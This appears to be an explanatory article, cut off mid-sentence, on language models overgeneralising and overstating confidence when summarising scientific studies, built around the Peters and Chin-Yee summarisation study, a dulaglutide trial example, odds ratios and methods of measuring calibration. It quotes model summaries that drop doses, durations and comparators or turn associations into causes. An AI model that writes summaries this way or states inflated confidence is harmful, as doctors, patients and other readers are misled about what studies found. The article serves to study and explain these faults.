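# Overconfidence of language models when simplifying scientific findings, and the risks in healthcare and finance

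## What does it mean for a model to be overconfident about science?

Language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can turn a dense paper into a readable paragraph within seconds, so students, journalists, researchers and doctors use them to summarise studies. These summaries can overgeneralise, which means they claim more than the study found, for instance by turning the result of a six-month trial into a general fact about a drug. A model can also be overconfident, which means it assigns more confidence to its answers than their accuracy justifies. People often call both faults "overconfidence" in everyday speech, but researchers measure them differently, and a model can have one without the other.

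### How a model writes a summary

A language model produces text one word or part of a word at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every candidate and selects one to add to the text. These probabilities reflect regularities in its training text. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, caution that current models arguably do not understand language or hold beliefs. A model's "confidence" is therefore a feature of the text it produces, such as a probability it outputs when prompted, and does not imply a feeling of certainty.

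The prompt is the text a user gives the model. The user may only ask for a summary of a pasted abstract, or may add instructions, such as a request to avoid inaccuracies. Everything in the prompt affects the probabilities of the words that follow.

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Suppose a model has reached the verb in a sentence about a drug trial, and "was" has a probability of 60% and "is" 40% (these numbers are invented). At a temperature of 1, the model picks "is" 40% of the time. Other temperatures raise each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescale the results to add up to 1. The chance of "is" falls to about 36% at T = 0.7 and about 31% at T = 0.5. At T = 0, the model always picks the more likely word. Programmers can usually set the temperature, but many chatbot websites don't let users do so.

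After initial training, developers usually train a model further on human feedback. People compare or rate the model's answers, and the developers adjust it to produce more answers like the ones the raters preferred. The model's writing therefore comes to reflect the wording raters liked, whether or not that wording was accurate.

### One trial and one summary

Dulaglutide, sold as Trulicity, is a once-weekly injection for type 2 diabetes. *Once-Weekly Dulaglutide for the Treatment of Youths with Type 2 Diabetes* (2022), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reports its main trial in young people. The trial randomly assigned 154 participants aged 10 to 17 to a placebo, a 0.75 mg dose or a 1.5 mg dose. The main measure was glycated haemoglobin, which tracks average blood sugar over the preceding months. After 26 weeks it had risen by 0.6 percentage points on placebo and fallen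 by 0.6 on the lower dose and 0.9 on the higher one. The change in body-mass index (BMI) did not differ between the drug and placebo.

The investigators concluded only that, at those two doses, dulaglutide improved blood sugar control more than placebo did through 26 weeks, without an effect on BMI. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, gave the abstract to LLaMA 3.3 70B, a Meta model now well behind the newest ones. Its summary described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in youths with type 2 diabetes.

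| | The investigators' conclusion | The model's claim |
|---|---|---|
| People | Youths with type 2 diabetes | The same |
| Dose | 0.75 mg or 1.5 mg once a week | Absent |
| Comparator | Placebo | Absent |
| Duration | 26 weeks | Absent |
| Other treatment | With or without metformin or basal insulin | Absent |
| BMI | No effect | Absent |
| Tense | Past ("was superior") | Present ("is") |
| Safety | No claim | "Safe" |

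The missing details matter in practice. On the drug's current label from the FDA, the US drug regulator, the highest recommended weekly dose is 4.5 mg for adults but 1.5 mg for young patients (*Highlights of Prescribing Information*, 2026). *CDTL Review and Division Summary Memo for Regulatory Action* (Archdeacon, 2022) records that the manufacturer still had to run a separate trial of the 3.0 mg and 4.5 mg doses in patients aged 10 to 17. The model's sentence does not distinguish those doses from the ones the investigators tested.

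The 26-week limit matters for a similar reason. The placebo group then began taking dulaglutide too, so the trial has no placebo comparison beyond that point. A doctor also can't infer from a comparison with placebo that dulaglutide works better than another diabetes medicine. The missing result on BMI could disappoint a patient, since dulaglutide is a GLP-1 receptor agonist, a class of drugs the public associates with weight loss.

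The added word "safe" has some basis in the study. The investigators assessed safety and reported in their abstract that the drug's safety profile in youths was consistent with that in adults, and that gastrointestinal side effects were more common than on placebo. But they left safety out of their conclusion, and the word "safe" alone doesn't convey what they found. In the placebo-controlled trials pooled on the FDA label, severe gastrointestinal reactions affected 1.4% of patients on placebo, 2.2% on 0.75 mg and 4.3% on 1.5 mg. The label also has a prominent warning about thyroid tumours, which the drug causes in rats; whether it does so in humans is unknown. In March 2026, according to its *Supplement Approval* letter, the FDA approved adding intestinal obstruction and severe constipation to the label's list of reactions that patients have had since the drug came on the market.

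None of this makes the model's sentence plainly false. Archdeacon agreed with the FDA's reviewers that the trial had revealed no new safety problem, and recommended approval for patients aged 10 and over. A doctor might fairly call the drug effective and safe for suitable patients of that age, at the approved doses. The sentence's fault is overgeneralisation, which occurs when a claim in a summary covers more people, times or actions than the claim in its source. Peters and Chin-Yee compared each summary with the original text and did not judge whether the original's conclusions were justified. By this definition, a summary may overgeneralise and still be true, or may match its source and be false because the scientists overstated their findings.

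Changing a few words is often enough to widen a finding. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* gives the example of a treatment that "was effective in this study" becoming one that "is effective" in the summary. The present tense extends a result from a particular group of patients to patients now. A summary can also turn a finding into advice, for example by changing "Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder benefit from cognitive behavioural therapy" to "doctors should recommend it". To decide whether to recommend the therapy, a doctor would also need to know about costs, harms and alternatives.

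### Confidence that exceeds accuracy

Overconfidence is the amount by which a model's average confidence exceeds its accuracy. Under the standard given in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025), when a person or a model reports 75% confidence over many answers, 75% of those answers should be correct. A model that reports 90% confidence on average and gets 75 out of 100 answers right is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

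A single answer rarely shows whether a model is overconfident. A weather forecaster who gives rain a 90% chance is not necessarily wrong if the day stays dry, because one in ten such days should be dry. To establish overconfidence, a researcher needs a set of answers, a measure of confidence for each, and a way to mark them right or wrong. Overgeneralisation, by contrast, can be identified in a single sentence by comparing it with the source.

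A model can be overconfident without overgeneralising. Suppose someone asks a model to summarise 100 trial abstracts, including the one for the dulaglutide trial, and to state the probability that each summary is correct. Its dulaglutide summary correctly reports the doses, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the absence of an effect on BMI. The model gives this summary and each of the other 99 a 99% probability of being correct. A checker then finds that only 80 are correct. The other 20 contain misplaced decimal points and swapped treatment groups, but none makes a claim broader than its source. The model is overconfident by 19 percentage points. Its confidence in the dulaglutide summary is too high even though that summary is correct, because only 80% of the summaries it rated at 99% were correct.

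Conversely, a model's confidence can be accurate even when its summary overgeneralizes. A second model could write that dulaglutide is an effective and safe treatment for youths with type 2 diabetes, and give this broad claim a 60% chance of being true. If about 60% of the claims it rates at 60% are true, its confidence is accurate. But the sentence still covers doses and treatment periods that the investigators didn't test.

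Real summaries often come close to this second pattern. Peters and Chin-Yee found cautious words such as "suggests" or "may" in many of the broad claims in their sample. One of their source abstracts reported that, among patients having a hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis, aspirin led to more symptomatic blood clots within 90 days than enoxaparin, another anti-clotting drug. In LLaMA's version, the study "suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing such clots after these operations. "Suggests" weakens the claim without narrowing it, and the summary omits both the 90-day period and the osteoarthritis. Nobody attached a probability to the sentence, so we don't know whether it expressed the right amount of doubt.

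### Why either fault leaves the reader too sure

Overgeneralisation misleads readers of a summary about what a study found, and overconfidence misleads them about how far to trust the finding. Basic probability theory shows why both errors make the finding seem stronger than it is.

Let N stand for the narrow claim, that dulaglutide at 0.75 or 1.5 mg beats placebo on blood sugar control in youths over 26 weeks. Let B stand for a broad reading of the model's sentence: the drug beats placebo in youths at every dose on sale, for as long as they take it. B can be true only if N is true, while N could be true and B false. Whatever the evidence, then,

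P(B) ≤ P(N).

Suppose the evidence justifies 80% confidence in N and 50% in B. A reader who sees B in a summary of a randomised trial from a leading journal may well give it the 80% that the trial justifies for N. That reader is 30 points too confident in B, even though the summary gives no number. If a summary words N correctly but states it with 99% confidence, a reader who accepts that figure is 19 points too confident. If a summary makes both mistakes and states B with 99% confidence, a reader who accepts the figure is 49 points too confident.

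Expressing suitable doubt removes only part of the harm. If a model correctly gives B a 50% probability, the reader will have the right degree of belief in B but may still assume that the investigators tested it. The reader also can't tell from the 50% which parts of the finding are uncertain. In this trial, the basic effect on blood sugar was clear, and the open questions were about higher doses and longer use. A doctor deciding whether to start a patient on 0.75 mg or go above 1.5 mg would want to know that.

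Readers can't detect either fault from the text alone. A sentence that omits the dose reads as smoothly as one that includes it, and a 99% confidence figure looks the same whether or not it is inflated. Many answers give no figure, so readers judge by the wording. Steyvers and Peters point out that people rely heavily on expressions of uncertainty, which models seem reluctant to use, so readers may trust a plain assertion more than they should.

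### Generics and their legitimate uses

Much of the trouble with scope comes from generics, which are present-tense claims about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "statins reduce heart attacks". "Many statins reduce heart attacks" is not a generic, because "many" is a quantity, though a vague one. Peters and colleagues point out that "people benefit from a Mediterranean diet" can refer to some people, many people or all of them.

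Generic sentences are inherently vague about how many cases they cover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* shows this with the question "how many ravens are black?", which can be answered with "all ravens" or "most ravens" but not with "ravens are black". Generics also allow exceptions. In an example from *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language*, one boy who does not play with trucks refutes "all boys play with trucks" but not "boys play with trucks". This makes an overbroad generic hard to catch, since a patient who does badly on a drug does not show that "the drug is effective" was wrong.

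Scientists use generics constantly, often with good reason. Lemeire's *Why Use Generic Language in Science?* gives the example "sound waves carry gravitational mass", from the title of a physics paper. Physicists read it as a claim about all sound waves, although the exact conditions remain open, and the generic lets them agree on the broad fact while they argue about the details. Generics are also concise, because experts can fill in what their field takes for granted. Another title, "Americans overestimate social class mobility", is based on comparing the average estimate in a sample of Americans with the true level. A social psychologist will know that, but a newcomer may conclude that most individual Americans make the mistake, which the researchers did not examine.

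Peters and Chin-Yee also accept that science needs broad claims. Researchers study samples to learn about people outside them, and the public reasonably wants to know what a result means for patients today. A generic becomes a problem when the evidence doesn't support such a broad claim, for example because the sample was unrepresentative or the researchers failed to rule out another explanation.

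A summary must also be faithful to its source. Repeating a generic that the scientists wrote is faithful, even if the generic was unjustified. But if they wrote a bounded claim, as the dulaglutide investigators did, a model that replaces it with a generic adds an inference, and readers who don't have the paper will attribute it to the scientists.

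## How often do models claim more than the study found?

Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts to measure how often models broaden findings. On medical abstracts, the results ranged from no net increase in broad claims for Claude 2 to a net increase of 73 percentage points for LLaMA 3.3 70B. How serious that is depends on what the researchers counted as a broad claim and which texts they used.

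### The texts, the models and the coding

Peters and Chin-Yee took 200 abstracts from eight journals. Half came from the medical journals *The Lancet*, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), *JAMA* and *The BMJ*, and half from *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Human Behaviour* and *Psychological Science in the Public Interest*. They also took 100 full articles on clinical studies from the four medical journals. Experts had already summarised each of these articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest of new research for doctors, so the models' summaries could be compared with the experts'.

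The study began in January 2024 with four models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, Meta's LLaMA 2 70B and Anthropic's Claude 2. In March 2025 the researchers tested six newer ones: ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot. They used some models through an API, a connection for programmers that lets the user set the temperature, and others through the ordinary chat websites. The study did not test Google's Gemini, and developers have since released newer models in all of these families.

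Two experts read what each text claimed about the study's results and labelled the text "generalised" or "restricted". They looked for generics, present-tense claims and recommendations, and one such claim was enough to make a text generalised. These examples come from the paper:

| Change | Abstract | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Particular group to generic | Disinformation "had strong detrimental effects on participants' climate change beliefs" | It "significantly undermines individuals' beliefs in climate change" (ChatGPT-4) |
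| Past to present tense | Drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats of one type | It "does not significantly increase" them (ChatGPT-3.5) |
| Description to recommendation | The findings "have immediate implications for government communicators" | "Government communicators should consider" more formal designs (Claude 2) |

A third researcher independently labelled 100 of the texts without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.79 and 0.95 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Other people can therefore apply the criteria consistently, but this doesn't show that the criteria identify harmful claims.

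### Results by model

The researchers used up to three prompts with each model. One asked for a summary of the main findings. Another told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, a phrase that had improved accuracy in earlier research. The third, the accuracy prompt, told it to stay faithful to the source and introduce no inaccuracies. The table shows how many generalised summaries each model produced from the 100 medical abstracts. Only 20 of the abstracts were generalised themselves.

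| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |

Peters and Chin-Yee emphasise the net increases after subtracting the abstracts' 20. These were 45 to 60% for ChatGPT-4o, 26 to 67% for DeepSeek and 69 to 73% for LLaMA 3.3. The LLaMA range excludes the step-by-step prompt, which produced an increase of 56%.

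These percentages are out of all 100 abstracts, but a model can only broaden the 80 that were restricted. With the plain request, LLaMA 3.3 added a generalised conclusion to 71 of those 80 (89%), ChatGPT-4o to 48, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 14. The opposite change was rare, and no newer model turned more than seven generalised abstracts into restricted summaries under any prompt.

Peters and Chin-Yee found no statistically significant difference between the abstracts and the summaries of any Claude model. Claude 2's counts were almost the same as the abstracts'. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 generalised summaries, compared with 20 generalised abstracts. In 22 cases it added a broad conclusion, and in 2 cases it removed one. If additions and removals were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. The researchers' regression, which also accounted for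 prompts, temperature and repeat tests, gave a p-value of 0.064, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up 6.4% of the time if there were no real one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did broaden claims, though less often than LLaMA 3.3 or ChatGPT-4o.

ChatGPT-4.5 had nearly the same count, 41, and a p-value of 0.047. Peters and Chin-Yee list it among six models that were significantly more likely than the abstracts to generalise. However, because they ran several regressions, they had set a stricter threshold of 0.025 for this one. At that threshold, only five of the ten models differed significantly from the abstracts.

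For the four older models, which summarised all 200 abstracts, nearly all the net increase came from medicine. Of the original abstracts, 108 were already generalised. Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts were, which by subtraction leaves 88 of the 100 non-medical ones, so the models had little room to broaden those. With the plain request, the non-medical count rose from 88 to 91 for GPT-4 Turbo, stayed at 88 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and fell to 86 for Claude 2 and 83 for LLaMA 2. The medical count for GPT-4 Turbo rose from 20 to 50 with the same request. The study is therefore mainly evidence of what happens when a model summarises cautious writing.

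### Odds ratios

Peters and Chin-Yee wrote that LLaMA 3.3's summaries were 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain generalised conclusions. Taken literally, this is impossible, since 39 times 20% is 780%. The figure is an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds = p / (1 − p).

An odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. The odds of a generalised conclusion are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 for the medical abstracts and 0.89/0.11, or about 8.1, for LLaMA 3.3's summaries after the plain request. Dividing 8.1 by 0.25 gives an odds ratio of about 32. The published ratio of 39 differs because it comes from the regression. Generalised conclusions were about four and a half times as common in LLaMA 3.3's summaries as in the abstracts.

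When an event is rare, an odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two probabilities. For common events, it can be far larger:

| Model | Generalised after plain request | Compared with the abstracts' 20% | Published odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 4.5 times | 39 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 3.3 times | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 2.3 times | 3.2 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | 2.1 times | 2.4 |
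| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | 2.0 times | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 1.6 times | 1.3 |

ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 differ by 24 percentage points in how often they overclaim, but one odds ratio is more than four times the other. Odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so they rise steeply as the probability nears 100%.

### Prompts and temperature

Across the models, asking for accuracy multiplied the odds of a generalised conclusion by 1.90 compared with the plain request (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The interval is wide, so the true effect could be slight or could more than triple the odds. DeepSeek changed most, from 46 generalised summaries with the plain request to 87 with the accuracy prompt.

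Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved the other way, from 31 to 24. It broadened 14 restricted abstracts with the plain request and 8 with the accuracy prompt. The step-by-step prompt had no significant effect overall, but LLaMA 3.3 fell from 89 to 76 while DeepSeek rose from 46 to 68. The researchers tried only one accuracy instruction on the abstracts, so different wording might not have the same effect.

Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 also reduced the odds of a generalised conclusion, by 76%. This figure again refers to odds, although Peters and Chin-Yee describe such summaries as "76% less likely". If half of a model's summaries generalise at 0.7, the odds are 1, and a 76% cut leaves odds of 0.24, or about 19% of summaries. For a model that generalises 89% of the time, the same cut leaves about 66%. A low temperature would therefore help a great deal with some models but still leave most summaries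 too broad in others.

The temperature result is based on 400 summaries. The summaries the researchers obtained through chat websites did not differ significantly from those generated at a temperature of 0.7. The tendency also persisted when the researchers repeated the tests on several models.

### Comparison with expert summaries

To compare models with people, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo (through the API), ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek each summarise the 100 full medical articles once, and ChatGPT-4 summarise them on three occasions, for a total of 600 summaries. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in these summaries as in the expert-written *Journal Watch* summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles they described.

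Peters and Chin-Yee express this result, an odds ratio of 4.85, as "almost 5 times as likely", but the difference in probability can be much smaller. If 40% of the human summaries generalised, their odds would be 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 3.23 for the models, which is a probability of about 76%. The models would then generalise 1.9 times as often as the experts. A fivefold difference in probability is possible only if 20% or fewer of the human summaries generalise, because the models' share cannot exceed 100%.

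The researchers present the shares for this comparison only in a chart, but an earlier review of the same digest suggests that the human share was well above 20%. In *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research*, Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee (2024) used similar criteria and found generalised claims in 79 of 143 *Journal Watch* summaries, or 55%. Starting from 55%, an odds ratio of 4.85 implies about 86% for the models, or roughly one and a half times as many. Both figures are approximate because the published ratio comes from a regression that accounts for differences between articles, but they suggest that a reader would often find broad claims in experts' summaries and even more often in models' summaries.

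The results also varied widely between models. Compared with the experts, the odds ratio was 2.1 for GPT-4 Turbo through the API, between 3.2 and 6.5 for ChatGPT-4, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The API result (p = 0.017) did not meet the researchers' threshold of 0.0125 for these comparisons. Four of the six sets of summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo or from ChatGPT-4, which ran on it, so the pooled ratio of 4.85 mostly reflects an old model. The researchers did not compare any Claude or LLaMA model with the experts.

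Several news reports overstated these results. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify findings, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries. The comparison with humans covered 600 summaries and did not include any Llama model. Times Higher Education's *AI research summaries 'exaggerate findings', study warns* (2025) presents the odds ratio of 39 as a likelihood 39 times as high, as does the paper itself. Dolan (2025), in *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies*, wrote that newer models' summaries were "up to 73% more likely" to overgeneralise, which treats a share of cases as a comparison between two rates.

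According to the press release from Utrecht University, where Peters works, models drew "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. That figure is for one model with one prompt, and it is the share of cases in which the conclusion was broader than the source. A broader conclusion is not necessarily inaccurate.

### Is a change of tense an error?

In the essay *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch argues that the study measures departures from an abstract's wording and cannot separate exaggeration from reasonable inference. The researchers' counts of each kind of change, recorded for the four older models, lend this some support. In all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of summaries they counted as overgeneralised equals the number that changed the past tense to the present. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, had 41 of each among its 200 summaries from the plain request. In practice,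 the headline measure seems to have depended on whether a summary put a past-tense finding in the present tense.

Recommendations accounted for little of the overclaiming. With the plain request, each older model turned a description into a recommendation in 3 to 6 of its 200 summaries, and a recommendation into a description in 4 to 10. The researchers don't give this breakdown for the newer models.

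Some changes of tense seem harmless. One abstract reported that, among adults with obesity, bariatric surgery "was associated" with a significantly lower incidence of obesity-associated cancer than no surgery. DeepSeek's summary described the same patients and comparison and still reported only an association, but changed "was associated" to "is associated". A doctor would probably draw the same conclusion from either sentence.

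Other summaries in the sample made much larger changes. One abstract described a procedure for patients whose blocked blood vessels put a leg at risk, and concluded that it "was safe and could be performed successfully". DeepSeek called it "a safe and effective treatment option", but performing a procedure successfully doesn't show that it works better than the alternatives. Another abstract reported that, among women with a history of gestational diabetes, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk", which turns an association into a cause. Peters and Chin-Yee present this as an example of a change in tense because their scheme has no category for causal claims.

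The count therefore gives mild and serious changes equal weight. It can also leave out claims that were broadened without changing any of the three features, such as when a summary drops the dose from a claim already in the present tense. To estimate harm better, someone would need to judge whether the evidence supports each reworded claim.

Grawitch also objects that abstracts are unusually cautious and that readers expect a summary to include some interpretation. The medical abstracts were cautious, but 88% of the non-medical ones were generalised. Full articles give authors more room to interpret their results, yet the models' summaries of them still had 6.72 times the articles' odds of containing a generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get the source's claims with their original scope. That standard suits a doctor checking what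 a trial found, but it may be stricter than a general reader needs.

### Are newer models worse?

Peters and Chin-Yee concluded that newer models tend to overgeneralise more, with ChatGPT-4.5 as an exception. The evidence is strongest for LLaMA. They ran both versions through the API at a temperature of 0.7, and the number of generalised summaries of the same medical abstracts rose from 51 with the older version to 89 with LLaMA 3.3. The published odds ratios, 2.6 for the older version and 39 for LLaMA 3.3, exaggerate the change because the older version also summarised non-medical abstracts that left little to broaden, whereas LLaMA 3.3 summarised only medical ones. Calculated from the medical counts alone, the ratios are about 4 and 32.

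OpenAI's models show no steady trend. Their counts on the medical abstracts were 34 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 for GPT-4 Turbo, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 41 for ChatGPT-4.5, the newest of the four. The researchers obtained the first two counts through the API and the other two through the chat website. OpenAI does not disclose the website's temperature, and a chat website can add instructions that the user never sees.

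Whether a model is used through an API or a website may matter a good deal. When GPT-4 Turbo summarised full articles through the API, its odds of generalising were 2.8 times those of the articles themselves. Through the ChatGPT website, the ratio was between 4.5 and 9.0 on the three occasions. The access method could also explain part of the difference between older and newer models, including Claude, whose count rose from 19 for Claude 2 through the API to 31 and 40 for the two newer versions through the website.

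A brief search found no repeat of the study on the models in use in late 2026. Grawitch informally tried the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's article, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reported that the same kinds of generalisation did not reliably appear. Newer models have since replaced both, and a trial on one article can't establish a rate, but the result is a reason not to assume that the 2025 percentages still apply.

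*Not too long do read* (2025) examines different faults in model-written summaries. It reports that extremely short summaries of scientific papers varied widely in length and could be harder to read than the abstracts.

### Human overstatement and spin

Scientists often claim more than their own studies support. In their 2024 review, Peters and colleagues read all 533 prospective studies that the four medical journals had published between January 2022 and May 2023, and found at least one generalised claim in 53.5% of them. They also looked for signs that the evidence justified these broad claims, which the later study of models did not do. They found no evidence that articles with broader claims had larger or more nationally diverse samples. In 88% of the articles with generalised claims, the investigators gave no reason to think that people in other countries resembled their participants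 in the relevant ways.

Of the 335 articles that mentioned limits on how far their results would generalise, 175 still made generalised claims.

The rate ranged from 19% of articles in *JAMA* to 84% in *The Lancet*. *JAMA* tells authors to avoid overgeneralisation, while *The Lancet* asks for a "general interpretation" of the results. Peters and colleagues suggest that these instructions may explain some of the difference. They also cite DeJesus and colleagues, who noted that requirements such as short research highlights may encourage generics in psychology journals.

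The review's 53.5% is much higher than the 20% that Peters and Chin-Yee found for medical abstracts from the same journals. A full article contains many more sentences than an abstract, and one broad claim anywhere was enough to count. So some of the broad conclusions that models added to abstracts may resemble claims that the scientists made elsewhere in the paper. A doctor who reads only the model's summary couldn't tell whether they do, or see the limitations that the scientists stated alongside those claims.

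Overstatement is also common outside medical journals. According to the review, earlier research had found generics in 70 to 89% of studies in fields such as psychology and experimental philosophy, and exaggerated conclusions in up to 40% of medical press releases. Those figures are based on different definitions, so they can't show whether LLaMA 3.3 exaggerates more than a press office. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that *Journal Watch* is a demanding comparison, because experts write it for other experts and have less incentive to promote a finding than a university media office does. Several models made broader claims than these experts, but how models compare with journalists or press officers is still unknown.

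Scientists also sometimes overstate their own findings, and comparing a summary with its source cannot detect this. "Spin" is wording or emphasis that makes results look better than they are. *Less is More* (2026) cites studies of biomedical papers that found abstracts that left out information, reported harms incompletely or drew conclusions stronger than the evidence supports. Researchers still commonly use abstracts as the reference summaries in datasets for scientific summarisation, so a system trained on these datasets can learn to reproduce the same faults.

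Spin may be widespread. In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, a language model flagged possible or probable spin in 296 of 663 psychiatric abstracts, or 44.6%. The model had first rated each of 60 abstracts with known answers four times, and 95.8% of its ratings were correct. In that test it missed no spin but flagged some abstracts that had none, so the 44.6% may be a little high. The study did not test whether the model would leave spin out of a summary, which is a different task from recognising it on request.

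In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) gave full articles to GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model, and asked it to rate how strongly the abstract, discussion and conclusion each stated the main result. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in abstracts and conclusions than in discussions. This does not necessarily conflict with the low rate of generalised claims in medical abstracts, because Thelwall compared how strongly different parts of a paper stated one result, while Peters and Chin-Yee looked for any broad claim. An abstract that says, in the past tense, that a drug clearly worked for the study's participants makes no broad claim, but it is still stronger than a discussion that expresses doubt about the same result. Thelwall's ratings also depend on how well GPT-OSS 120B judges the strength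 of a claim.

Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Trial Files*, describe a newsletter in which a language model summarises the abstracts of new randomised trials for doctors in general internal medicine. A model that preserved every abstract's conclusion exactly would score perfectly on Peters and Chin-Yee's measure, but would still repeat any spin in those abstracts to the doctors.

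## How is calibration measured?

To tell whether a model is overconfident, researchers need to collect a confidence score for each of many answers and compare the scores with how accurate the answers were. The result depends on how they obtain and compare the scores.

### Getting a confidence figure

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model for it. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) ended each four-option question by asking for the probability that the answer was correct, as a whole number from 0 to 100. They told the models that 100 meant complete certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the options. The number a model gives is its stated confidence. This method works with any chatbot because it needs only the text of the answer.

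However, a model generates its stated confidence in the same way as any other text. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most frequent answers made up 78 to 92% of its replies. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible numbers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 most often gave 95. When the researchers changed the scale to run from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's replies fell clearly outside it. A stated 95% may therefore partly reflect a model's tendency to produce certain numbers.

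Researchers can also calculate a model's confidence from its token probabilities, which it computes when choosing the next token (a word or part of a word). Suppose a model is about to give the letter of its answer to a multiple-choice question. It assigns 60% to A, 12% to B, 6% to C, 2% to D, and the other 20% to tokens that aren't options. The four options total 80%, so the model's confidence in A is 60% divided by 80%, or 75%.

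Reading confidence from token probabilities takes one pass through the model and gives finer-grained figures than asking the model how confident it is, but the developer has to make the probabilities available. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, could get probabilities for only the five most likely tokens from GPT-4o, and no usable probabilities from DeepSeek's models or OpenAI's o3.

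A token probability also measures how likely the next token is, not how likely the answer is to be true. If a model has just written "therefore the answer should be C", the letter C becomes very likely however poor the reasoning was. In free text, the probability of a correct answer can also be split among many wordings. A method called P(True) avoids the problem of multiple wordings. As Steyvers and Peters describe it, the researcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability of the token "true".

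Steyvers and Peters report that token probabilities have consistently distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence has. Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence was usually slightly closer to accuracy than token probabilities were in the three models they could compare. Both findings can be true, since a confidence measure can distinguish right answers from wrong ones well and still be too high overall. The models in the second comparison also wrote out their reasoning before answering, which distorts token probabilities.

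The remaining method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the commonest answer appears:

agreement = (samples giving the commonest answer) / (all samples).

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs with 50 samples per question, so 40 matching answers would mean 80% agreement. When answers are free text, someone must first group those that mean the same thing, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) proposes a way to do this. Sampling needs no access to the model's internals, but ten samples cost about ten times as much as one.

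Agreement also depends on the temperature. A lower setting raises it, although the model knows no more than before.

A more serious weakness is that a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly. In Ding's data, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples for most of a set of graduate-level science questions, and 48% of those repeated answers were wrong. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites research in which error detectors based on consistency did worse than chance on repeated mistakes. Reasoning before answering may make such mistakes more common. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched a reasoning mode on and off in the same models and found that two wrong answers to a question were more likely to match when it was on.

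The methods are not interchangeable. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five small Qwen2.5 models and found almost no correlation (0.09) between stated confidence and a measure taken from the models' internal computations. If researchers report "confidence" without explaining how they measured it, their results are hard to compare with those of other studies.

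### Turning answers into scores

For example, a model might answer ten questions. It states 90% confidence in six answers, four of which are right, and 60% confidence in the other four, three of which are right.

A calibration plot shows this as a graph, with confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side. The researcher sorts the answers into bins, which are groups with similar confidence, and plots one point per bin. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the formal condition for perfect calibration, which in simplified form is

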